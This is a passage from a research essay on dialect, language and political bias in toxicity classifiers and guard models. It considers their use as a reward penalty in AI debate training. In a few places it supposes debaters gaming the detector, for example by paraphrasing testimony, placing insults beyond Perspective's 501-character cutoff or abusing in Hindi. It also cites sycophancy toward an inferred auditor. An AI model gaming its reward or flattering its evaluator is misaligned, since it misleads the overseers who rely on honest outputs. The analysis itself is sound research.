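These figures depend heavily on the estimate of dialect. The dialect model uses words, not grammar, so the tweets it most confidently identifies as AAE may contain more slang and swearing than AAE usually does. Sap and colleagues point out that many African Americans don't use AAE in every context, or at all, and that other people use it too. The labels are another weakness, because a tweet counts as harmless only if the crowd workers thought it was. If they mistook ordinary AAE for abuse, some of the classifier's apparent successes were also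 false positives, and 46.3% is too low.

As a check on the dialect estimates, Sap and colleagues ran the classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by 4,132 people who had reported their race in a survey. The first classifier assigned an average probability of being offensive of 20.0% to tweets by Black authors and 13.5% to tweets by white authors. In another large set of tweets, grouped by dialect, its averages were 38.7% for AAE and 18.5% for the other dialect. The gap by race is smaller, as one would expect if Black authors often write tweets without marked AAE features. Nobody had labeled either set for toxicity, so these figures measure how readily the classifier flags tweets, not how often it is wrong. Treating the gap as error requires assuming, as Sap and colleagues openly do, that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects.

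AI debaters usually write formal English, so a dialect gap would rarely affect their own prose. It would matter more when they quote people. If a debater's best evidence against the park fine is testimony from an AAE speaker who sleeps there, paraphrasing the testimony may earn more reward than quoting it accurately.

### Telling annotators about the dialect

Sap and colleagues also tested whether knowing more about a tweet would change how annotators labeled it. Mechanical Turk workers rated 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five ratings per tweet in each. One group saw only the text. A second group also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. A third group was encouraged to consider the author's likely race directly. The table shows how often workers answered yes about AAE tweets.

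| | Text only | Dialect shown | Likely race suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could be offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to the worker | 26.9% | 23.2%* | 18.0% |

(The asterisk marks a result that does not differ reliably from the text-only condition.)

The tweets were the same in all three conditions, so some of the toxicity that classifiers learn to see in AAE comes from the way researchers set up the labeling task. The experiment doesn't establish which labels are right. About 75% of the workers were white, and some may have marked fewer tweets as offensive because they didn't want to seem prejudiced. (Annotators' political beliefs also affect how they label such text.)

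Only the information about dialect would apply to AI debate, where annotators could learn that a phrase is ordinary in the English dialect the debater uses or quotes.

### Why retraining did not remove the gap

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried several ways to train a classifier to ignore dialect, using the larger of the two Twitter collections with the spam removed.

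One method trains two models together. The first receives only the estimated dialect probabilities, and the second receives the whole tweet. Because the first already accounts for whatever dialect alone can predict, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. The researchers then discard the first model and use the second.

The other methods remove training examples that are too easy. Easy examples can often be classified from a surface clue, such as a swear word in an abusive tweet. Zhou and colleagues tried different ways of choosing a third of the data to keep, and hoped that a classifier trained on that third would depend less on such clues. For comparison, they also trained one on a random third.

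| Training data or method | Harmless AAE tweets wrongly flagged | Flag rate, Black authors | Flag rate, white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Two models, one for dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Random third | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% |
| Easiest third | 19.5% | 16.3% | 8.5% |
| Most ambiguous third | 16.0% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
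| Relabeled AAE tweets | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Keeping only the hardest third of the data reduced false positives on AAE more than the other filtering methods did, but it did not reduce the relative gap between Black and white authors. The classifier flagged Black authors 1.74 times as often as white authors with the original data, and 1.84 times as often with the hardest third. Both groups received fewer flags, but the drop was proportionally larger for white authors. A designer who checked only false positives on AAE would not have seen that the gap remained.

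The standard classifier wrongly flagged 65% of the harmless tweets that contained swear words. The most effective method lowered that to 44%, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. Part of the difficulty is that swearing does help predict the labels. The test labels also came from the same annotators as the training labels, so a classifier that stops repeating an annotator's mistake is marked wrong, and a fairer classifier can get a lower score.

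The last row of the table comes from changing the labels. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If a tweet had a toxic label but a classifier judged its rewritten version harmless, they changed the label to harmless. They relabeled 954 of 8,260 toxic AAE tweets. This reduced the relative gap in flag rates to 1.53, the smallest of any method, and gave the fewest false positives on AAE.

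However, GPT-3's rewrites sometimes removed swear words along with the dialect, for example by turning "fuck with this" into "like this". That may be a fair translation, since the phrase expresses approval, but in other tweets the swearing might be the insult. The researchers checked 50 of the new labels and on average agreed with 84%. They warn against using the method in practice and recommend hiring AAE speakers or experts to label the tweets.

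Their results suggest that a designer should spend money on better labels before trying cleverer training.

### Newer classifiers and moderation models

The dialect gap found in the classifiers of 2019 also appears in at least some later open models. Ghimire ran toxic-bert on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 tweets in standard American English, again using the dialect estimates from Blodgett and colleagues. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for the AAE tweets and 0.148 for the standard English tweets. For "identity hate", one of the model's more specific categories, the AAE average was almost nine times as high, though both averages were below 0.05.

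These tweets were not matched in meaning, and nobody checked which of them were toxic. The median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets produced the high average, and some of those may be toxic. Toxic-bert is also an older model, and its makers now recommend a successor that Ghimire did not test. The study shows that people can still download a detector with a large dialect gap, but it provides little evidence about the best detectors of 2026.

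Many platforms are now replacing such classifiers with language models. Some use general-purpose models with a written policy in the prompt. Others use guard models, trained specifically to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four models of each kind on reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group have adopted as terms of pride or friendship. The test used 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs and judged by at least five members of the relevant community. Agreement between the models and the community's majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. It was lowest for the slur that Black people have reclaimed, on which nearly every model scored zero or below. WildGuard, an open guard model, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs.

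The comparison was a little unfair to the models. Annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, while the models' basic prompt only described the task. The general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, also date from 2024. Even so, the generative systems mostly did better than Perspective, which was near the bottom.

Chance and Chang also tried better instructions, with uneven results. Adding definitions of reclaimed and hostile usage made GPT-4o and Gemma 2 more accurate but Llama 3.1 less accurate. For ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, they added a statement that reclaimed language does not violate the policy. The model's average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, as intended, but also by 0.06 for hostile ones. A designer who adds "do not penalize dialect" to a detector's prompt should check whether real abuse in that dialect escapes the penalty.

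Debaters would mention identity groups far more often than they would use slurs. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guard models on tens of thousands of web sentences that mention a gender or a region.

| Guard model | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged | Mentions of men flagged | Mentions of women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
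| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The rates are all so high because the sentences had already triggered at least one of four filters that developers use to clean training data. The rates count every flagged sentence, including those flagged correctly. A list of sexual words matched 76.8% of the transgender mentions and 48.5% of the cisgender ones, so web pages that mention transgender people may contain more sexual material, and the guard models could be reacting to that. A template test like the one Dixon and colleagues ran would show whether the models are reacting to the sexual material or to the identity terms themselves.

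Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide which they would remove from a training set. The students would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that the guard models flagged. This figure probably overstates the models' errors, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

One of the sentences accuses the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in large numbers of foreigners as part of a drive for votes. None of the four filters flagged it, but all three guard models did, and a student wanted to keep it because removing it would lose a political point of view. A single example can't show that guard models are more likely to flag attacks from the right, and the study has no matching accusation against Republicans. But Qwen3Guard has a category for politically sensitive topics, which accounted for 22.8% of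 its unsafe verdicts on sentences that no filter had flagged. Anyone who used that model unchanged as a toxicity penalty could penalize debaters for discussing politics.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, compared older and newer systems on the same text. The English part of their test has 973 harmless sentences that look like hate speech, for instance because they quote a hateful remark in order to condemn it. A word list flagged 53% of them and an open toxicity classifier flagged 52%. The larger of two Qwen3Guard models flagged 26%, but PolyGuard, another recent guard model, flagged 61%. (Two of the researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety systems, but they did not test its products. The guard models were also doing a job they weren't built for, since their makers designed them to screen requests to chatbots.)

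Progress therefore varies by system. A good guard model can halve the false alarms on such sentences, while another of about the same age can produce more of them than a word list. It is less certain whether the dialect gap has narrowed, because the tests of guard models cover slurs, mentions of groups and quoted hate, but not the grammar and everyday vocabulary of AAE. The leading general-purpose models of 2026 may handle all of these better than the models in the audits. A designer could check a model for the dialect gap with a swap test of only a few hundred pairs of sentences in AAE and standard English, written by people who speak both.

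### German, Hindi and Arabic

Toxicity scores can differ as much between languages as between dialects, and it is hard to predict which languages will score higher. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, found that tweets from three mainly German-speaking countries (Austria, Germany and Switzerland) had a median Perspective score of 0.075, compared with 0.023 for tweets from eight other European countries.

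German speakers might simply be ruder on Twitter, so the researchers also machine-translated tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored them again. The median score for the German tweets fell from 0.132 to 0.012. The translation program might have softened insults, but it would probably have done the same to Italian tweets. In a random sample, translating from German typically lowered a tweet's score by 0.085, while translating from Italian raised it by 0.006.

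Strangely, more than 10% of the German scores also took one of just a handful of values, identical to eight decimal places. Nogara and colleagues looked for a cause in letters such as ä and ö, and then in particular words, but found none. Perspective's model is closed, so they could not inspect it.

A median of 0.132 is far below the usual thresholds of 0.5 to 0.7, so most German tweets would pass. But because German scores are shifted upward, a moderator using Perspective would, on average, have acted against four times as many tweets and users in German as in the English translations. Two debaters who made the same case in German and English could likewise receive very different penalties.

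Perspective could also score abuse too low. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A debater whose reward depended on these scores could have been abusive in Hindi with almost no penalty.

Newer systems still have this problem. Sabadin and colleagues tested the five systems in eleven languages, on sentences that native speakers had written or checked. Besides the harmless look-alikes, the test includes implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The table shows the results for the two larger guard models in some of the languages.

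| Language | Harmless flagged, Qwen3Guard | Harmless flagged, PolyGuard | Implicit hate missed, Qwen3Guard | Implicit hate missed, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 60.7% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 65.4% | 15.9% | 5.5% |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 61.2% | 24.3% | 5.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 69.0% | 63.4% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 56.7% | 77.1% | 40.0% |

Both models barely distinguish hateful from harmless sentences in Hindi, and they flag fewer of both than in other languages. Hindi therefore has the lowest rate of false alarms, and an audit that measured only false positives would make the models appear to treat Hindi speakers best. A debater penalized for text that Qwen3Guard flags would usually lose no reward for demeaning a group in Hindi, but would nearly always lose reward for doing so in English.

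Sabadin and colleagues also used the ranking measure from the Mformer tests, on which guessing scores 0.5. The average score across nine of the languages was 0.65 with a small Qwen3Guard model and 0.81 with the larger one. In Arabic the score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. The larger model therefore had a wider gap between languages, so a designer can't assume that upgrading a detector will make its performance more even across them.

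Some of the gap between languages in any such comparison is due to chance. If a detector had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and an auditor tested it on 100 sentences in each, the best and worst languages would still differ by 9.2 percentage points on average. With 400 sentences in each, the expected difference is 4.6 points. Sabadin and colleagues recommend testing about 200 sentences per language to detect a language whose error rate is 10 points higher, and about 800 to detect a difference of 5 points. They also recommend subtracting the gap that chance alone would produce. The differences for Arabic and Hindi in the table are much too large to be due to chance.

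### The end of Perspective

Many researchers treated Perspective as the standard measure of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers compared it with other detectors in 83 of these papers, and used it to evaluate language models' output in 61, to measure online discussion in 50, and to filter language models' training data in 29. Perspective was free, fast and available in 18 languages, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day.

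*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), an influential set of tests for language models, used Perspective partly because researchers had examined its limitations thoroughly. Newer detectors might be better, but were largely unproven. That was a reasonable argument for any one study, but once most studies had followed it, their results shared the same errors.

The service will shut down on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool. Jigsaw is not offering users direct help with moving to another tool.

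Hartmann and colleagues draw lessons from the closure for anyone who builds a successor, and several apply to a penalty in AI debate. The first concerns versions, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without letting users choose which one they got. When other researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts, about 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way. Rescoring the output of 37 language models also changed their ranking. If scores shifted like this during training, a debater would get a different reward for the same argument. The designer can avoid the problem by storing the detector and running it locally.

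Scores also need a stable meaning. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted Perspective's scores to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose that a score of 0.7 really meant a 70% chance of toxicity in such a dataset. In debates where only one passage in ten is toxic, the odds would be

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.26

which is a probability of about 21%. A designer who set the threshold at 0.7 and expected most flags at that score to be correct would be badly wrong.

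Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity required a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but its annotators could apply the label if either was true. Jigsaw's tool also transferred poorly to political rudeness. On tweets by members of Congress, its F1 score against human judgments of incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

Perspective also had an undocumented limit: it scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or roughly 80 words of English. A debater whose whole speech was submitted at once could have learned to put its insults after that point.

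A detector used to reduce a model's toxicity should not also be used to measure the result. Developers used Perspective both to filter their training data and to check the finished model. If Perspective misclassified African American English as toxic, the model was trained on less of it and then scored better for avoiding it. The same problem would arise in debate if a designer penalized toxicity with one detector and used that detector to judge whether the penalty had worked.

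Hartmann and colleagues list ten requirements for a successor, including fixed versions, separate results for each language, open training data and a way to account for who is speaking to whom. They find no available classifier with both a fixed version and a clear definition of what it measures. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Guard models that take a written policy let the designer choose the definition, but the prompt then becomes part of the measuring instrument and needs a version number too.

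Before the shutdown, Hartmann and colleagues collected Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They published the scores with identifiers in place of the texts, so users must obtain the original datasets. For datasets that also have human labels and information about dialect or language, a designer could still compare a new detector's errors with Perspective's for each group.

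## Experiments that vary who labels the text

Audits usually count a detector as wrong when it disagrees with the annotators, but other annotators might have labeled the text differently. Some researchers have tested this by changing who labels the same text. Telling annotators about a tweet's dialect changed their labels, which can also depend on their politics, country and moral values. Researchers can also replace the annotators with language models that are trained on partisan sources or instructed to play a political character.

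Annotators in these experiments judged whether text was offensive, racist, hateful or unacceptable, not whether it moralized. The results are therefore better evidence about penalizing toxicity than about penalizing moral language.

### Annotators' politics and beliefs

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies in the United States. In the first, 641 Mechanical Turk workers rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts contained swearing, five were in African American English (AAE) and five expressed prejudice against Black people, with no overlap. One of the swearing posts just complained about mosquito bites. About 59% of the workers were liberal and 29% conservative.

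The workers also answered questions about seven attitudes: support for the freedom to say offensive things, belief that hate speech is harmful, racist beliefs (resentment of racial minorities, or denial that racial inequality exists), traditionalism, belief in a "correct" way to use English, empathy and altruism. The table shows how some of the answers correlated with the ratings.

| | Anti-Black posts rated racist | AAE posts rated racist | Swearing rated offensive |
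|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08* | 0.17 |
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Valuing free offensive speech | −0.47 | – | – |
| Seeing hate speech as harmful | 0.53 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Belief in correct English | −0.17 | – | 0.11 |

(A dash means no reliable link. The asterisk marks a result just short of the usual standard.)

Conservative annotators saw less racism in the anti-Black posts and more offense in the swearing. Measured by squared correlation, politics accounts for 19% of the variation in ratings of anti-Black posts, 3% for swearing and less than 1% for AAE.

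The second study had more posts (571) and fewer annotators (173). Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. Conservatism was more clearly linked to ratings of AAE posts than in the first study, with conservatives rating them as both more offensive and more racist. But these posts could also contain swearing or slurs, so conservatives may have been reacting partly to those words rather than the dialect. The link was strongest for posts with a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed.

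Neither study found that Black and white annotators rated AAE differently. Recruiting more Black annotators without asking about their attitudes or their own dialect may therefore not make a detector fairer to AAE.

Few AI debaters would write anything like the worst of these posts, but one of the anti-Black posts asked why there is no white history month, and a politer version of that complaint could easily come up in a debate about school curricula. A detector that copied the labels of a mostly liberal panel would be more likely to flag it than one that copied the labels of a mostly conservative panel. Brady and colleagues guarded against this problem by balancing liberals and conservatives among the annotators who labeled tweets for outrage. According to Sap and colleagues, some makers of hate-speech collections instead chose annotators for their liberal views.

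Scores from Perspective, a commercial detector, did not clearly match liberal annotators' ratings more closely. On anti-Black posts, its toxicity scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. On AAE posts, its scores better matched the ratings of traditionalists and of people who believed in correct English. I wouldn't make much of this, because the difference between the two correlations narrowly missed statistical significance and toxicity is not the same as racism.

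### Annotators in different countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) describes a labeling experiment with 4,309 people from 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each person rated the offensiveness of 40 English comments on a five-point scale and filled in the newer moral foundations questionnaire, which separates equality from proportionality. At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

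Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, compared offensiveness ratings across eight regions. On a scale where 0 means not offensive at all, the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, but 0.80 in both Oceania and the region that includes China, Japan and Vietnam. Ratings differed reliably between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. The differences were somewhat smaller, but still present, among the half of participants who received a definition of extremely offensive language.

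Differences between individuals were much larger, explaining 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. Individual differences average out in a large panel, but national ones remain if everyone on the panel comes from the same country. With 100 annotators from one country, the individual share shrinks from 39.5 to about 0.4, while the 3.6 for country and region stays the same. Adding more annotators from that country therefore makes the detector more consistent without reducing its national slant.

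Moral values also predicted the ratings. People who scored one point above their country's average on care gave ratings 0.14 points higher, and those who scored one point above it on purity gave ratings 0.05 points higher. Americans on the left tend to score higher on care and those on the right on purity, so this doesn't suggest that either side is generally quicker to take offense.

The regions disagreed most about comments that mention a social group, such as Muslims or transgender people (the standard deviation of the regions' majority votes was 0.47), less about comments chosen for their ambiguity (0.41), and least about comments with moral language (0.31). The last result doesn't show that the regions would agree on which comments a penalty on moral language should cover, because the participants were judging offense, and people in Cairo and Sydney could agree that a comment about duty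 is inoffensive but disagree about whether it is moralizing.

Some moral arguments did divide annotators by region. One commenter classed abortion and same-sex marriage with adultery and theft, and asked whether Americans' growing support for them changes God's law. Majorities in the Arab countries, the Indian region, Latin America and North America found the comment offensive, while majorities in Western Europe, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa and the region around China did not. This split doesn't match a simple division between the West and everyone else, or between religious and secular countries.

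Labels still vary by country when all the annotators come from English-speaking countries. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), Lee, Jung and colleagues asked 1,061 people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States to label 1,580 English posts as hate speech or not. Each post got labels from five people per country, and the majority vote set that country's label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often (83.7%), and Singapore and South Africa least often (74.0%).

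Two panels can disagree without any cultural difference between them, because majorities of five are unstable on borderline posts. To measure this effect, Lee and colleagues drew random groups of five from all the annotators who had labeled a post. These groups disagreed about 19% of the time, compared with 21% for an average pair of countries and 26% for the most distant pair, Singapore and South Africa. Nationality therefore added only about two percentage points of disagreement for an average pair and about seven for the most distant one.

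Even those seven points may not be entirely cultural, because the researchers recruited Singaporeans through one online platform and South Africans through another. They examined 400 of the disputed posts and found that annotators disagreed most often because of sarcasm and their personal opinions on divisive topics. The influence of personal opinions is a particular worry for debates, where nearly every topic is divisive.

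### Training on left-wing or right-wing sources

A detector could be politically uneven even if its annotators were perfectly balanced, because its earlier training also affects its output. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* using RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that researchers often turn into classifiers. They continued training four copies of it, one each on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums and right-leaning Reddit forums, after filtering out text that looked hateful. They then trained all four to detect hate speech using the same labeled examples.

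Overall, the four versions performed almost equally well, with balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hateful text and on harmless text) between 88.3% and 88.8%. The table shows their scores by the group that the hate speech targeted.

| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
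| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the left-leaning versions were better at detecting hate speech against minorities, and the right-leaning versions at detecting hate speech against dominant groups such as men and white people. Their table supports the claim about minorities well, but the claim about dominant groups is weaker because the version trained on right-leaning Reddit had the worst score of all on hate speech against men. Most of the gaps are only a point or two.

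These differences are still worth knowing about because the annotators can't have caused them. Every version had the same labels, and the differences came from training on ordinary political news and discussion. Today's language models were trained on far more of both than RoBERTa was, in proportions that their developers seldom publish.

Feng and colleagues also combined the partisan versions into one detector, which reached 90.2%, compared with 88.8% for the best single version. Political variety may not explain all of the gain, because combining models often improves accuracy whatever their politics, and they compared the combined detector only with single models.

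### Strict detectors and partisan detectors

Two detectors can disagree because one is stricter and flags more text of every kind, including attacks on both the left and the right. They can also disagree because one is politically biased and flags attacks on liberals more often than equally hostile attacks on conservatives, or the reverse.

An overly strict detector penalizes both debaters about equally if they write equally many hostile passages, and a designer who notices this can raise the threshold. A detector biased against one side penalizes that side's debater more. No single threshold can fix this bias, because raising the threshold enough to stop flagging one side's harmless passages also lets through more of the other side's abuse. The overall flag rate won't reveal the bias, since too many flags on one side can offset too few on the other.

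Two groups of people can be equally strict on average and still differ in how strictly they rate comments about particular targets. In *That is Unacceptable*, Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) had 57 activists, researchers and students, mostly Italian, rate YouTube comments about controversies involving six celebrities. They used the annotators' answers to the moral foundations questionnaire to sort them into a group of 16 who gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity, and a group of 41 who gave these less weight. Both groups had an average rating of 2.03 on a scale from 1 (totally acceptable) to 4 (totally unacceptable).

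Yet the groups differed reliably on the comments about four of the six celebrities. The group of 16 was stricter about comments on the television host Ellen DeGeneres (2.27 versus 2.05) and more lenient about comments on the online personality Andrew Tate (1.66 versus 1.78). The differences are small, and a comment about a celebrity doesn't necessarily attack that celebrity. Many of the comments about J.K. Rowling, for example, defended her and attacked the actors who had criticized her. But a designer who compared only the groups' overall averages would have concluded that the annotators' moral values made no difference.

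### Models with political personas

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, looked for both kinds of bias in language models. They had six models, three for text and three for images with captions, take the Political Compass Test while playing each of 200,000 personas, which are short descriptions of invented people. The test uses 62 statements to place a person on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. The researchers then had the models classify hateful content while playing the personas with the most extreme results.

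On 10,000 general posts, personas changed the text models' average accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points. One small image model lost 6.5 points. Accuracy can stay nearly the same even when a model flags more posts. The largest model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, flagged 31.5% of the posts under right-wing authoritarian personas and 36.7% under left-wing libertarian ones. Of the five extra flags per 100 posts, about two were correct and three were mistakes, so accuracy fell by just one point.

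For a more political test, the three text models classified 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. Human annotators had labeled all of them hateful. The researchers compared left-wing and right-wing personas using the odds ratio

OR = [L / (1 − L)] / [R / (1 − R)]

where L is the share of posts that a model flagged under left-wing personas and R the share it flagged under right-wing ones. A ratio above 1 means that the left-wing personas flagged more. For example, the largest model flagged 69.6% of the attacks on liberals under left-wing personas and 51.0% under right-wing ones, which gives a ratio of about 2.2.

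| Target of the attack | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Llama 3.1, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 2.14 | 1.98 | 2.19 |
| Communists | 2.47 | 1.63 | 1.78 |
| Democrats | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.93 |
| Left-wingers | 2.12 | 1.74 | 2.23 |
| Right-wingers | 1.76 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Republicans | 1.54 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Conservatives | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

In the smallest model, left-wing personas flagged more attacks on every group, including conservatives. In the two larger models, each side's personas were more sensitive to attacks on their own side.

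A rough calculation separates the two effects. Let S be how much stricter the left-wing personas are in general, and T how much more each side's personas respond to attacks on their own side. Then

OR for attacks on the left = S × T

OR for attacks on the right = S / T

Taking the geometric mean of the ratios within each side gives S = 1.88 and T = 1.11 for the smallest model, so its personas differed mostly in strictness and only slightly in which side they favored. For Qwen, S is 1.11 and T is 1.46, and for the larger Llama, S is 1.12 and T is 1.81. The personas in these two models differed little in overall strictness and mostly in partisanship.

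The difference matters for a debate in which one side attacks liberals and the other attacks conservatives, with ten hostile passages each. If the passages were like the Reddit posts, switching the larger Llama from left-wing to right-wing personas would change the expected number of flagged passages from 7.0 to 5.1 for the debater who attacks liberals, and from 5.4 to 6.2 for the one who attacks conservatives. The debater who attacks conservatives would then be penalized more heavily. The same switch in the smallest model would lower the number for both debaters, from 6.6 to 4.8 and from 5.6 to 4.2, and the one who attacks liberals would still be penalized more heavily.

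Civelli and colleagues suggest that the effect may grow with model size, but they acknowledge that Qwen and Llama differ in other ways too, which leaves only one direct comparison between a small and a large model of the same family. A stronger effect in larger models also doesn't necessarily mean that they are more partisan. They may simply be better at playing a character, since a model that acts as a committed partisan when asked to is following instructions.

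The test also can't measure false positives, because annotators had labeled every post hateful. False positives might matter more in debates, where a detector could flag fair criticism of a party. Measuring them would require adding harmless political posts to the test.

### Models without a persona

A designer would probably not tell a detector to be a socialist or a nationalist, so the relevant behavior is the model's default. The political test shows that a prompt can push a model in either direction, but it doesn't show the default, because Civelli and colleagues published no results for the same posts without a persona. The default might lie halfway between the two sets of personas, match one of them, or be stricter than both.

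Older models did lean toward particular annotators by default. When Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4 their posts without assigning it a character to play, it agreed with the American labels 80.6% of the time and the Singaporean labels 74.7%. Unclear cases don't explain the gap, because on posts where a country's own annotators were unanimous, GPT-4 still agreed with 95.3% of the American labels and 87.1% of the Singaporean ones. When asked whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", GPT-4 agreed with the Singaporean labels slightly less often, at 73.3%.

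Defaults also differ between models. When Lo and colleagues gave their YouTube comments to six small models, OLMo agreed more closely with the group of 41 annotators on five of the six celebrities, while OPT-IML usually agreed more closely with the group that valued loyalty, authority and purity. Neither is close to a leading model of 2026, but the result is a reason not to assume that all language models share the same default politics.

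More recent work has focused on political questionnaires. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, with 300 variations in wording, answer format and other details. Most models leaned libertarian and left on average, but their positions depended heavily on those details. A result near the center was also ambiguous, because a model that answers at random lands there too. In hate-speech detection, the personas mattered less than model size and the group being attacked.

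Even a model's default answer may depend on who it infers is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) compares the answers of six models with those of Democrats. A cue that the person asking was on the right moved the answers 0.47 further from the Democrats' on the study's distance scale. Describing the person as an ordinary American or a retiree moved them by less than 0.04, and describing the person as a student made almost no difference. When the models had to guess which answer the default questioner wanted, they picked the one typical of Democrats 75% of the time.

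A model's left-leaning answers to a questionnaire could thus partly reflect cues about the researcher. They are also weak evidence that the model would penalize one side more, since a model can favor higher taxes and still flag insults to both parties equally. But if these cues affect flags as well as opinions, a stray phrase in a detector's prompt or in the debate it is scoring could make the detector partisan.

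A designer can check for that by swapping the parties in a set of political posts, some hostile and some merely critical, so that "Democrats would wreck this city" becomes "Republicans would wreck this city". The designer should run both versions through the exact prompt that the penalty will use, then run them again with an added line that hints at the user's politics. If the detector is only strict, it will flag the two versions about equally often. Some insults have no good counterpart on the other side ("communist" and "fascist" are not quite a pair), so people from both parties should check that the two versions are equally harsh.

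## Experiments with reward models and AI debates

A skewed detector does limited damage when a researcher only uses it to measure debates, because someone can correct the figures later. But if its score is part of a debater's reward, the debater learns to write what scores well and can stop using a style of argument altogether.

The usual kind of reward training lets a model pursue reward but holds it close to its starting behavior. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the outcome as

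new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

where β sets how much the reward counts against staying close, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each flag lowers the reward by λ, which multiplies a speech's probability by exp(−βλ), so the effects of several flags compound.

Suppose a detector flags 30% of the sentences in one moral vocabulary and 20% in another, and the flags fall independently. The first flag rate is only 1.5 times the second, but a ten-sentence speech has a 2.8% chance (0.7¹⁰) of avoiding every flag in the first vocabulary and a 10.7% chance (0.8¹⁰) in the second. If a debater starts out using both vocabularies equally often and both are equally persuasive, a penalty strong enough to eliminate flagged speeches leaves nearly four speeches in the second vocabulary for every one in the first. A weaker penalty would shift the mix less, and a debater that learned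 to rephrase only the flagged sentences could keep more of the first vocabulary.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes a similar process that begins with the annotators. If they tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model learns to give agreement higher scores, and training on those scores can make agreement even more common.

### Making language models less toxic

The closest evidence on training against a detector comes from two 2021 studies in which researchers used toxicity classifiers to make language models less toxic, then measured what else the models had lost. Neither study used the toxicity score as a reward, and the models in both were tiny by today's standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

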